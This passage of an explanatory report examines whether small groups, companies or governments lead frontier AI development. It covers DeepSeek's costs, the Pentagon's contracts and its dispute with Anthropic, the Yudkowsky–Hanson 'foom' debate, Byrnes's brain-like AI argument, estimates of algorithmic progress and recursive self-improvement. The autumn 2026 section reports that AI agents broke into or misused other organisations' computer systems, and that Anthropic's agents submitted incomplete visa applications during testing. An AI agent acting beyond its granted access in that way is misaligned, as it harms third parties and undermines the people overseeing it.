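The main evidence against the importance of huge budgets comes from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 and hired many young graduates of Chinese universities. In December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as the best American chatbots on many tests. In January 2025 it released R1, which worked through problems step by step before answering. A week later Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI developers needed so many chips.

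DeepSeek's technical report puts the cost of its model's final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from this figure, though newspapers widely reported that DeepSeek had built the model for less than $6 million.

| Expense | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
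| Final training run of V3 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| Extra training to turn V3 into R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek |
| High-Flyer's computer cluster of 2021 | 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) | High-Flyer |
| All the servers available to DeepSeek | about $1.6 billion | estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis |

The last figure is nearly 300 times the first and is the least certain, because SemiAnalysis had no access to the company's accounts. But High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022, so DeepSeek started with equipment that few universities could have afforded.

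The low price of the final run was still an achievement. American developers also spend much more on research than on final training runs, so V3's final run should be compared with GPT-4's, which cost far more. DeepSeek saved much of the money by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for any one token. The formula for training computation counts only the parameters in use, so this cut the calculations to about one-eighteenth. Hinton and three colleagues had published the basic idea in 1991, and Google researchers had applied it to large language models in 2017.

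DeepSeek therefore relied heavily on published work. R1 came out four months after OpenAI had shown with its o1 model that the approach could succeed, and OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Catching up is easier than leading, as the Nth Country Experiment and the Soviet bomb project suggested for nuclear weapons. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money.

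DeepSeek is also less of an outsider than its reputation suggests. High-Flyer, an established financial firm, funded it as a research group that didn't need to make money soon, much as Xerox funded PARC. Still, DeepSeek shows that a company with no reputation in the field could get near the front with perhaps one or two billion dollars of equipment, when its American competitors were planning to spend tens of billions.

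The best open-weight models remain fairly close behind the best models of any kind. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months. The gap shows how soon anyone can download a comparable system, but not how soon a small group could make one, because well-funded Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, train most of the strongest open-weight models.

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord and wanted to make a free equivalent of GPT-3. Their largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and a cloud company lent them the chips to train it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* lists it among the largest freely available models in early 2022, but notes that these were ten to a hundred times smaller than industry's. EleutherAI widened access to large models and contributed to research,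 but its models were never the most capable.

### Companies that departing researchers started

Most successful new AI companies were founded by people who had recently worked at established ones. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Seven of the transformer's eight inventors later started companies, and the eighth joined OpenAI. In 2023, three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded the Paris company Mistral, which raised €105 million within about a month. Sutskever, who co-invented AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion the following April, before it had a product.

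New AI companies have found it harder to stay independent than to start. In 2022 Suleyman left Google and co-founded Inflection, which raised more than $1.3 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of his staff and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. That August Google rehired Shazeer through a similar deal with Character.AI, for which it paid a reported $2.7 billion. Amazon hired the founders of a third company, Adept. In each case the large firm hired the people it wanted without formally buying the company.

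This record probably makes departing researchers look more successful than they are, because nobody keeps a complete list of those who left and failed. Still, it suggests that large firms have the same weakness as Fairchild, whose founders left to start Intel. They can train researchers and pay for their work, but cannot always persuade them to stay when their ideas go unused. Departing researchers take years of practical experience with them, including the kind Aum Shinrikyo could not get from stolen documents.

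### Why governments followed

Governments paid for much of what came before AlexNet, but no military or government agency built AlexNet, the transformer or ChatGPT. The Pentagon's research agency supported American AI laboratories from the 1960s, though it cut that support several times. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's initial capital in 1987. American national laboratories did some of the early research on the extreme ultraviolet light that ASML's machines use to print chips.

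One reason is that AI developers, unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, had customers besides the government. People who played video games paid for the development of graphics chips, and advertisers and cloud customers paid for the data centres. By 2021 governments were spending much less than companies. Ahmed and his co-authors report that American agencies outside defence put $1.5 billion into academic AI research that year, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI.

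Governments also had no clear goal to set. In 1941 the MAUD Committee could say how large a bomb would be and roughly when it could be ready. In 2017 nobody could have told a government what a transformer would do, and the Army's trouble in writing a specification for an aeroplane suggests that an official attempt might have gone badly. Fear of rivals spread quickly after ChatGPT was released, but by then the companies had the staff, the computers and several years' experience.

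Many employees of AI companies did not want to work for the military. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video, and the company let the contract expire. Most AI researchers in the 2010s could earn far more at a company and did not think of their country as being at war, whereas scientists at Los Alamos had believed they were racing Nazi Germany to build an atomic bomb.

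China's government tried harder to lead. It published a national plan for AI in 2017, and the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters in 2021. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* notes that Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models developed outside industry. Even so, the best-known Chinese models now come from companies.

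A government might have a secret programme in artificial intelligence, as GCHQ did in cryptography, and could plausibly be ahead on some technique. It would find it much harder to hide a computing project as large as those of the leading companies, because the project would need as much electricity as a power station produces and a large share of the chips made by one closely watched Taiwanese manufacturer.

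### Governments as customers and supervisors

The Pentagon began buying frontier AI in earnest in 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon's AI office had awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a month after awarding OpenAI the same amount. Even if the Pentagon pays the full $800 million, that is less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) nevertheless describes an intimate relationship between the military and all four companies, drawing on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

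Because the military was buying a product with many other customers, the seller could try to set conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which also barred other defence contractors from using its technology on military work. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks. By September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

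A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate one by two votes to one in September, according to Adevărul. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's published wording doesn't explain why the Pentagon accepted those limits but not Anthropic's. The dispute suggests that the American government can do without any one of these companies but would struggle if it lost them all.

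The American project that most resembles an official race is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. It mainly applies AI to scientific research and leaves the building of frontier models to companies, although people compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. The latest large awards gave $159 million to 12 projects, for work such as modelling a fusion device and designing enzymes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026).

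The Genesis Mission's budget is modest for a project that has drawn such a comparison. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have added $2.5 billion in compute, model access and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Anthropic alone was spending $5 billion on compute about every three and a half months in early 2026. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that funding limited what the mission could achieve. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting money to the mission from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

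In the autumn of 2026 the American government moved towards supervising the companies, after AI agents had broken into or misused other organisations' computer systems. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) The force has 120 days to report, until early February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a draft remit under which the force would consider whether to make AI laboratories report security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. Some Democrats in Congress objected that a task force cannot replace enforceable rules.

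Clayton favours holding companies responsible for what their systems do. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, he cited the incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites, as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to keep foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

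None of these measures gives the government its own frontier model. To get one, it would probably have to hire or take over a company that already knows how to train them, as Britain did with jet engines when it nationalised Power Jets.

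## Whether a small group could still build superintelligence first

The leading AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on computers, so a small group could overtake them only with a method that needs far fewer. Some people think such a method exists and would lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this view against Robin Hanson in a long blog exchange in late 2008, and again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Their book covers both debates.

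### The debate of 2008 and 2011

Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve over weeks or hours, rather than years, until it could quickly produce inventions that would take people decades. He called this "foom", and he expected the rest of the world to hardly change in the meantime. In 2011 he and Robin Hanson often pictured the system as a brain in a box in a basement.

A program that was good at programming could rewrite itself, including the parts that did the rewriting, whereas Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains. Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten important insights, or even one or two, separated the AI of the time from human ability. He pointed out that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees' and attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He also guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer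 from 2008, or maybe from 1996.

He expected these gains to stay with whoever made them. AI researchers in 2008 used so many different designs that an improvement to one program was usually no use in another. He thought even two AIs of the same design might form concepts of an apple so different that neither could use the other's.

Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster, but he expected the AIs, their owners and everyone who traded with them to speed up together. He thought that what a mind knows matters more than how it is designed. In 2011 he imagined giving some people better brains and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He thought ordinary people with access to everything society had learned would still outcompete them. He also expected AI designs to converge, as car designs did after early inventors had tried steam, which would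 make it easy for developers to copy one another.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what lets one competitor get far ahead. Hanson's list includes a design that depends on a few crucial choices, early wins that make later wins easier, and valuable resources that the first to arrive can easily seize. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. So they disagreed mainly about how strong each effect would be in AI.

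### How the predictions turned out

In 2023 a blogger went through the book looking for predictions that events had since tested, and found five fairly clear ones.

| Prediction | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What had happened by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand, is a promising route to AI | No | Yes | Systems that learn from text had left Cyc far behind |
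| Computer copies of human brains will come before designed AI | No | Slightly more likely than not | Designed AI was far ahead |
| Developers will easily reuse in one AI what another has learned | No | Yes | Developers often built new systems on networks that others had already trained |
| Developers will easily share improvements to AI methods | No | Yes | Most used neural networks, often transformers, so an improvement for one use often helped with others |
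| Great AI advances will need great amounts of compute | No | Yes | Nearly every major advance had used more compute |

The blogger judged Hanson slightly more accurate than Yudkowsky, mostly because of compute. The decade after AlexNet would have greatly surprised anyone who had believed Yudkowsky about compute.

Other predictions were harder to score. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without human games, and soon played better than any person. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge counts for little. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view. In a 2021 discussion Yudkowsky said that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because systems like GPT-3 had arrived sooner, and with simpler designs and wider abilities, than even he had argued. The blogger searched the book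 for the argument Yudkowsky remembered making and could not find it.

Readers disputed the scores too. Some pointed out that developers usually train each new model from scratch instead of reusing the old one, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected about sharing. Another thought Yudkowsky did better overall, even though he had dismissed large, simple neural networks.

The compute requirement matters most for small groups, because they can't afford a billion-dollar training run. Yudkowsky later attributed the need for so much compute to the limitations of researchers, not to a basic fact of computer science. If he is right, a much cheaper method exists but hasn't been found. The success of the expensive method doesn't rule that out, but the people looking for a cheap one did not succeed first.

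The debate also combined the question of whether a small or large group builds the first superintelligence with the separate question of whether that group then widens its lead over everyone else.

| | The builder pulls far ahead | Others stay close |
|---|---|---|
| **A small group is first** | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Bitcoin, which thousands of imitators followed |
| **A large developer, or many together, are first** | Yudkowsky in 1999, on nanotechnology | Hanson |

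### A brain-like method

*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) revived the argument that a small group could build superintelligence first. Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make future AI safe, expects today's language models to stall and a different kind of AI, which learns the way a brain does, to succeed. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance instead think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

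Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the cortex have to fit into the human genome, which is small. Yet people with this brain design learned to farm, do science and fly to the moon, none of which their ancestors needed to do on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very general learning algorithm exists and that nobody yet knows how it works.

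He guesses that a program using this algorithm could learn from scratch to human level on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford that. He thinks that once the method did anything impressive, its developers would need zero to 30 more person-years of work, over at most about two years, to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models automate AI research, assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

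The low figure rests on a difference in how the two kinds of AI would learn. Language models begin by imitating human writing, which quickly brings them close to human ability but gives them little guidance on how to exceed it. A brain-like program would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did. Byrnes argues that whatever lets such a program reach human level would probably let it keep improving.

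His scenario therefore doesn't depend on self-improvement. He explains this with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

speed of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

People who expect language models to take off suddenly usually assume that improving AI is hard and getting harder, but that research effort will grow even faster because AIs will do research. Byrnes assumes that improving AI will be easy, so a few people could make very fast progress.

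Byrnes thinks the new method will come from researchers who try out ideas on toy models and publish the results and code online. They could also draw on roughly 100,000 papers about the details of the brain. In this report's terms, this small group would be connected outsiders or university staff rather than an enclave.

### Replies to Byrnes

If such a powerful method existed, someone would probably have found it already, because it would be worth a fortune. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable technology for years, but he gives examples of ones they did overlook, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Bitcoin is a good example because most of its parts had been available for a decade before Nakamoto combined them.

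One reader of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* objected that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm, and saw no reason to expect it within five or ten years. Another replied that experiments on the right scale have only just become affordable. By a rough estimate, a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, about as many as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the second reader expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later.

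A third reader noted that researchers have designed several alternatives to the transformer that match it but do not clearly beat it. This suggests that design matters less than scale. But someone else replied that they may all share the limits of one general approach.

New technologies also tend to work badly at first. If the first brain-like programs were clumsy but promising, large companies would notice and could run the method on hundreds of thousands of chips. Partly for this reason, one researcher put the chance of a pure basement scenario at about 3 per cent. In that scenario, a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

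The same researcher thought that the huge investment in AI since 2008 was evidence against the basement view, by about two to one. Evidence of that strength should lower someone's confidence in the view from 50 per cent to 33, but from 95 per cent only to about 90, so it won't settle an argument between confident people.

The most damaging complaint is that Byrnes mixes points few would dispute with claims he supports only by intuition. The brain shows that learning can be far more efficient than it is in today's AI, but not that a few people can find out how, or that their first version would run on a single graphics card. Byrnes says he won't use the post to defend his compute estimate or his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence.

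### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Byrnes predicts a very large jump in a short time, so it helps to know how often technologies make such jumps. In a study completed in 2020, the research group AI Impacts examined nearly forty historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a speed record had been rising by 1 mile an hour each year and then rose by 100 at once, that would count as a jump of 100 years.

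AI Impacts found ten events that clearly advanced some trend by more than a century's usual progress at once, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. The ten included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Jumps of this size are rare, and probably rarer than they appear in the study, because the researchers chose many of the trends after someone had suggested that they contained a jump.

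Nearly all of the ten were feats of heavy engineering that required a state or a large company. The clearest exception came in 1987, when physicists at the universities of Houston and Alabama discovered a material that loses all electrical resistance at a much higher temperature than any known before. They were building on a discovery made by two researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1986.

The atomic bomb produced thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. A small group couldn't afford a jump like the bomb's, so it would need one in performance per dollar. Byrnes predicts such a jump, but a single discovery among physicists is weak evidence for it.

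### How quickly training gets cheaper

A small group might not need a new method if the existing one became cheap enough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that developers need less training compute each year to reach a given level of ability because they keep finding better algorithms and data. Published estimates of how fast this requirement falls vary enormously.

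In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found much slower progress in small training runs.

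The number of years it takes for a $1 billion training run to cost $1 million is log 1,000 ÷ log(yearly fall), if the price of computing stays the same:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from $1 billion to $1 million | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17.0 | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs |
| 3 times | 6.3 | Ho and colleagues |
| 6 times | 3.9 | a middle value, for illustration |
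| 10 times | 3.0 | Epoch AI |
| 16 times | 2.5 | MIRI, low estimate |
| 60 times | 1.7 | MIRI, high estimate |

Most of these rates would let a small company afford, within a few years, a project that only a giant company can afford now. Neil Thompson, who worked on the 2024 estimate, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that each year more people gain access to levels of AI performance that were previously unavailable to them.

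But this helps followers much more than leaders, because a small group can reproduce an old ability for less money while the leaders apply the same improvements to far larger runs. The compute in leading training runs has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Suppose a small group always has a thousandth of the leader's current compute. If the leader's compute grows 4.5 times a year and better methods give both a threefold gain each year, the group will match today's leading model in 6.3 years. It will need another 2.4 years to match the model the leader trains next year, so it keeps falling further behind. Cheaper training could make the small group first only if the leaders stopped or slowed down.

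Many improvements also work best for those who already have a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models, one at a time, to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that much of what looks like cleverer algorithms may be the result of more compute.

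Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of this as a formula:

ability = compute × (compute or quality of algorithms, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a group's ability is its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but quality counts only up to the amount of compute. A group with 10 units of compute and algorithms of quality 5 would have an ability of 50. Algorithms of quality 10 would raise that to 100, but even algorithms of quality 1,000 would raise it no further. A company with 100 units of compute could use those same algorithms to reach 10,000. If AI worked anything like this, a brilliant idea would be worth far more to a large company than to the small group that had it.

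DeepSeek is an intermediate case. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares its V3 model with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 11 times as many chip-hours to train, on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's methods saved a lot of compute, but the most useful ones work best at large scale.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is due to uncertainty. Ho and colleagues estimated that the necessary compute halves every 2 to 22 months, which means it falls by a factor of between 1.5 and 64 each year. That range covers every row of the table.

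The studies also measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI included the later stages, which have improved a lot since 2023. Estimates that use similar definitions tend to agree, and Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), lists three that put the fall at a factor of about three or four a year.

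Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which model they start from. A critic replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that its result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had apparently used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose a wasteful company uses ten times as much compute as an efficient rival to reach the same ability, and a year later the rival can reach it with a third of the compute it first used. The compute needed has fallen by a factor of 3 from the rival's first model, but by a factor of 30 from the wasteful company's model.

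Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The higher one is the better guide to how soon a small group can match a particular famous model, and the lower one to how fast the best methods are improving. The highest estimates are probably still too high, because newer models have often seen the test questions during training or been specially prepared for the tests.

### AI that does AI research

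A developer might get far ahead of its rivals if its own AI did most of its research. AI companies published many figures on this in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff moving from chatbots, which helped with short pieces of code, to agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before it introduced its coding agent in early 2025. The code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold from 2024 to the spring of 2026.

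Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's, its Mythos Preview model made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August.

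These numbers are strong evidence that AI now does a lot of the work, so it is already more than the ordinary research tool Byrnes expected language models to remain. They are weaker evidence of how much faster the research goes, because more code isn't always better code and the $600 a day measures only spending. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People also judge their own gains poorly. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers were slower with AI, though they thought it had sped them up.

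Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether such gains are large enough to feed on themselves. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a developer hired no more people and bought no more chips. In their model it would if

return to research × research gained per point of ability × ability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year. From data on past models, they set the last term at 6.5. The middle term must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

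Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 per cent a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. So the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself, especially as the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been growing.

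They also list obstacles that could stop an acceleration soon after it began, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, a shortage of good data, or a lack of easy further improvements. They did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by two of the paper's authors, calls the calculation very loose. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that algorithms that work best at large scale could support a plausible argument on either side.

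### Whether one developer pulls away

Accelerating AI progress need not favour a single company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats progress as feeding on itself if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, a test similar to Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction. In the paper's model, when several developers share what they learn, the whole field can pass this threshold even though none of them would alone.

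For example, suppose that each improvement at one company leads to 0.6 further improvements there and another 0.6 at a second company that learns from it. Each company alone is below 1, but together they reach 1.2. This is close to what Hanson expected in 2008. But it depends on companies sharing what they learn, and the leading ones now publish much less about their methods than before.

A small lead could matter more if progress sped up. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another when its AI makes its research three times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made as much progress as would previously have taken a year. The follower is still four months behind, but the gap in ability is three times as large. The follower could narrow it by hiring the leader's staff or copying its methods. The leader could widen it by buying more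 chips with the extra revenue from its better models, which a small group with no customers could not do.

So far no company has kept the lead for long. By Epoch AI's count, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Some of these changes probably reflect tiny differences between nearly equal models, and the count leaves out models that companies haven't released. Still, it is good evidence that large developers were able to catch one another during those years. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, AI's contribution to its own research was still too weak then to sustain an acceleration, so the count doesn't show whether rivals would keep up once that contribution was strong enough.
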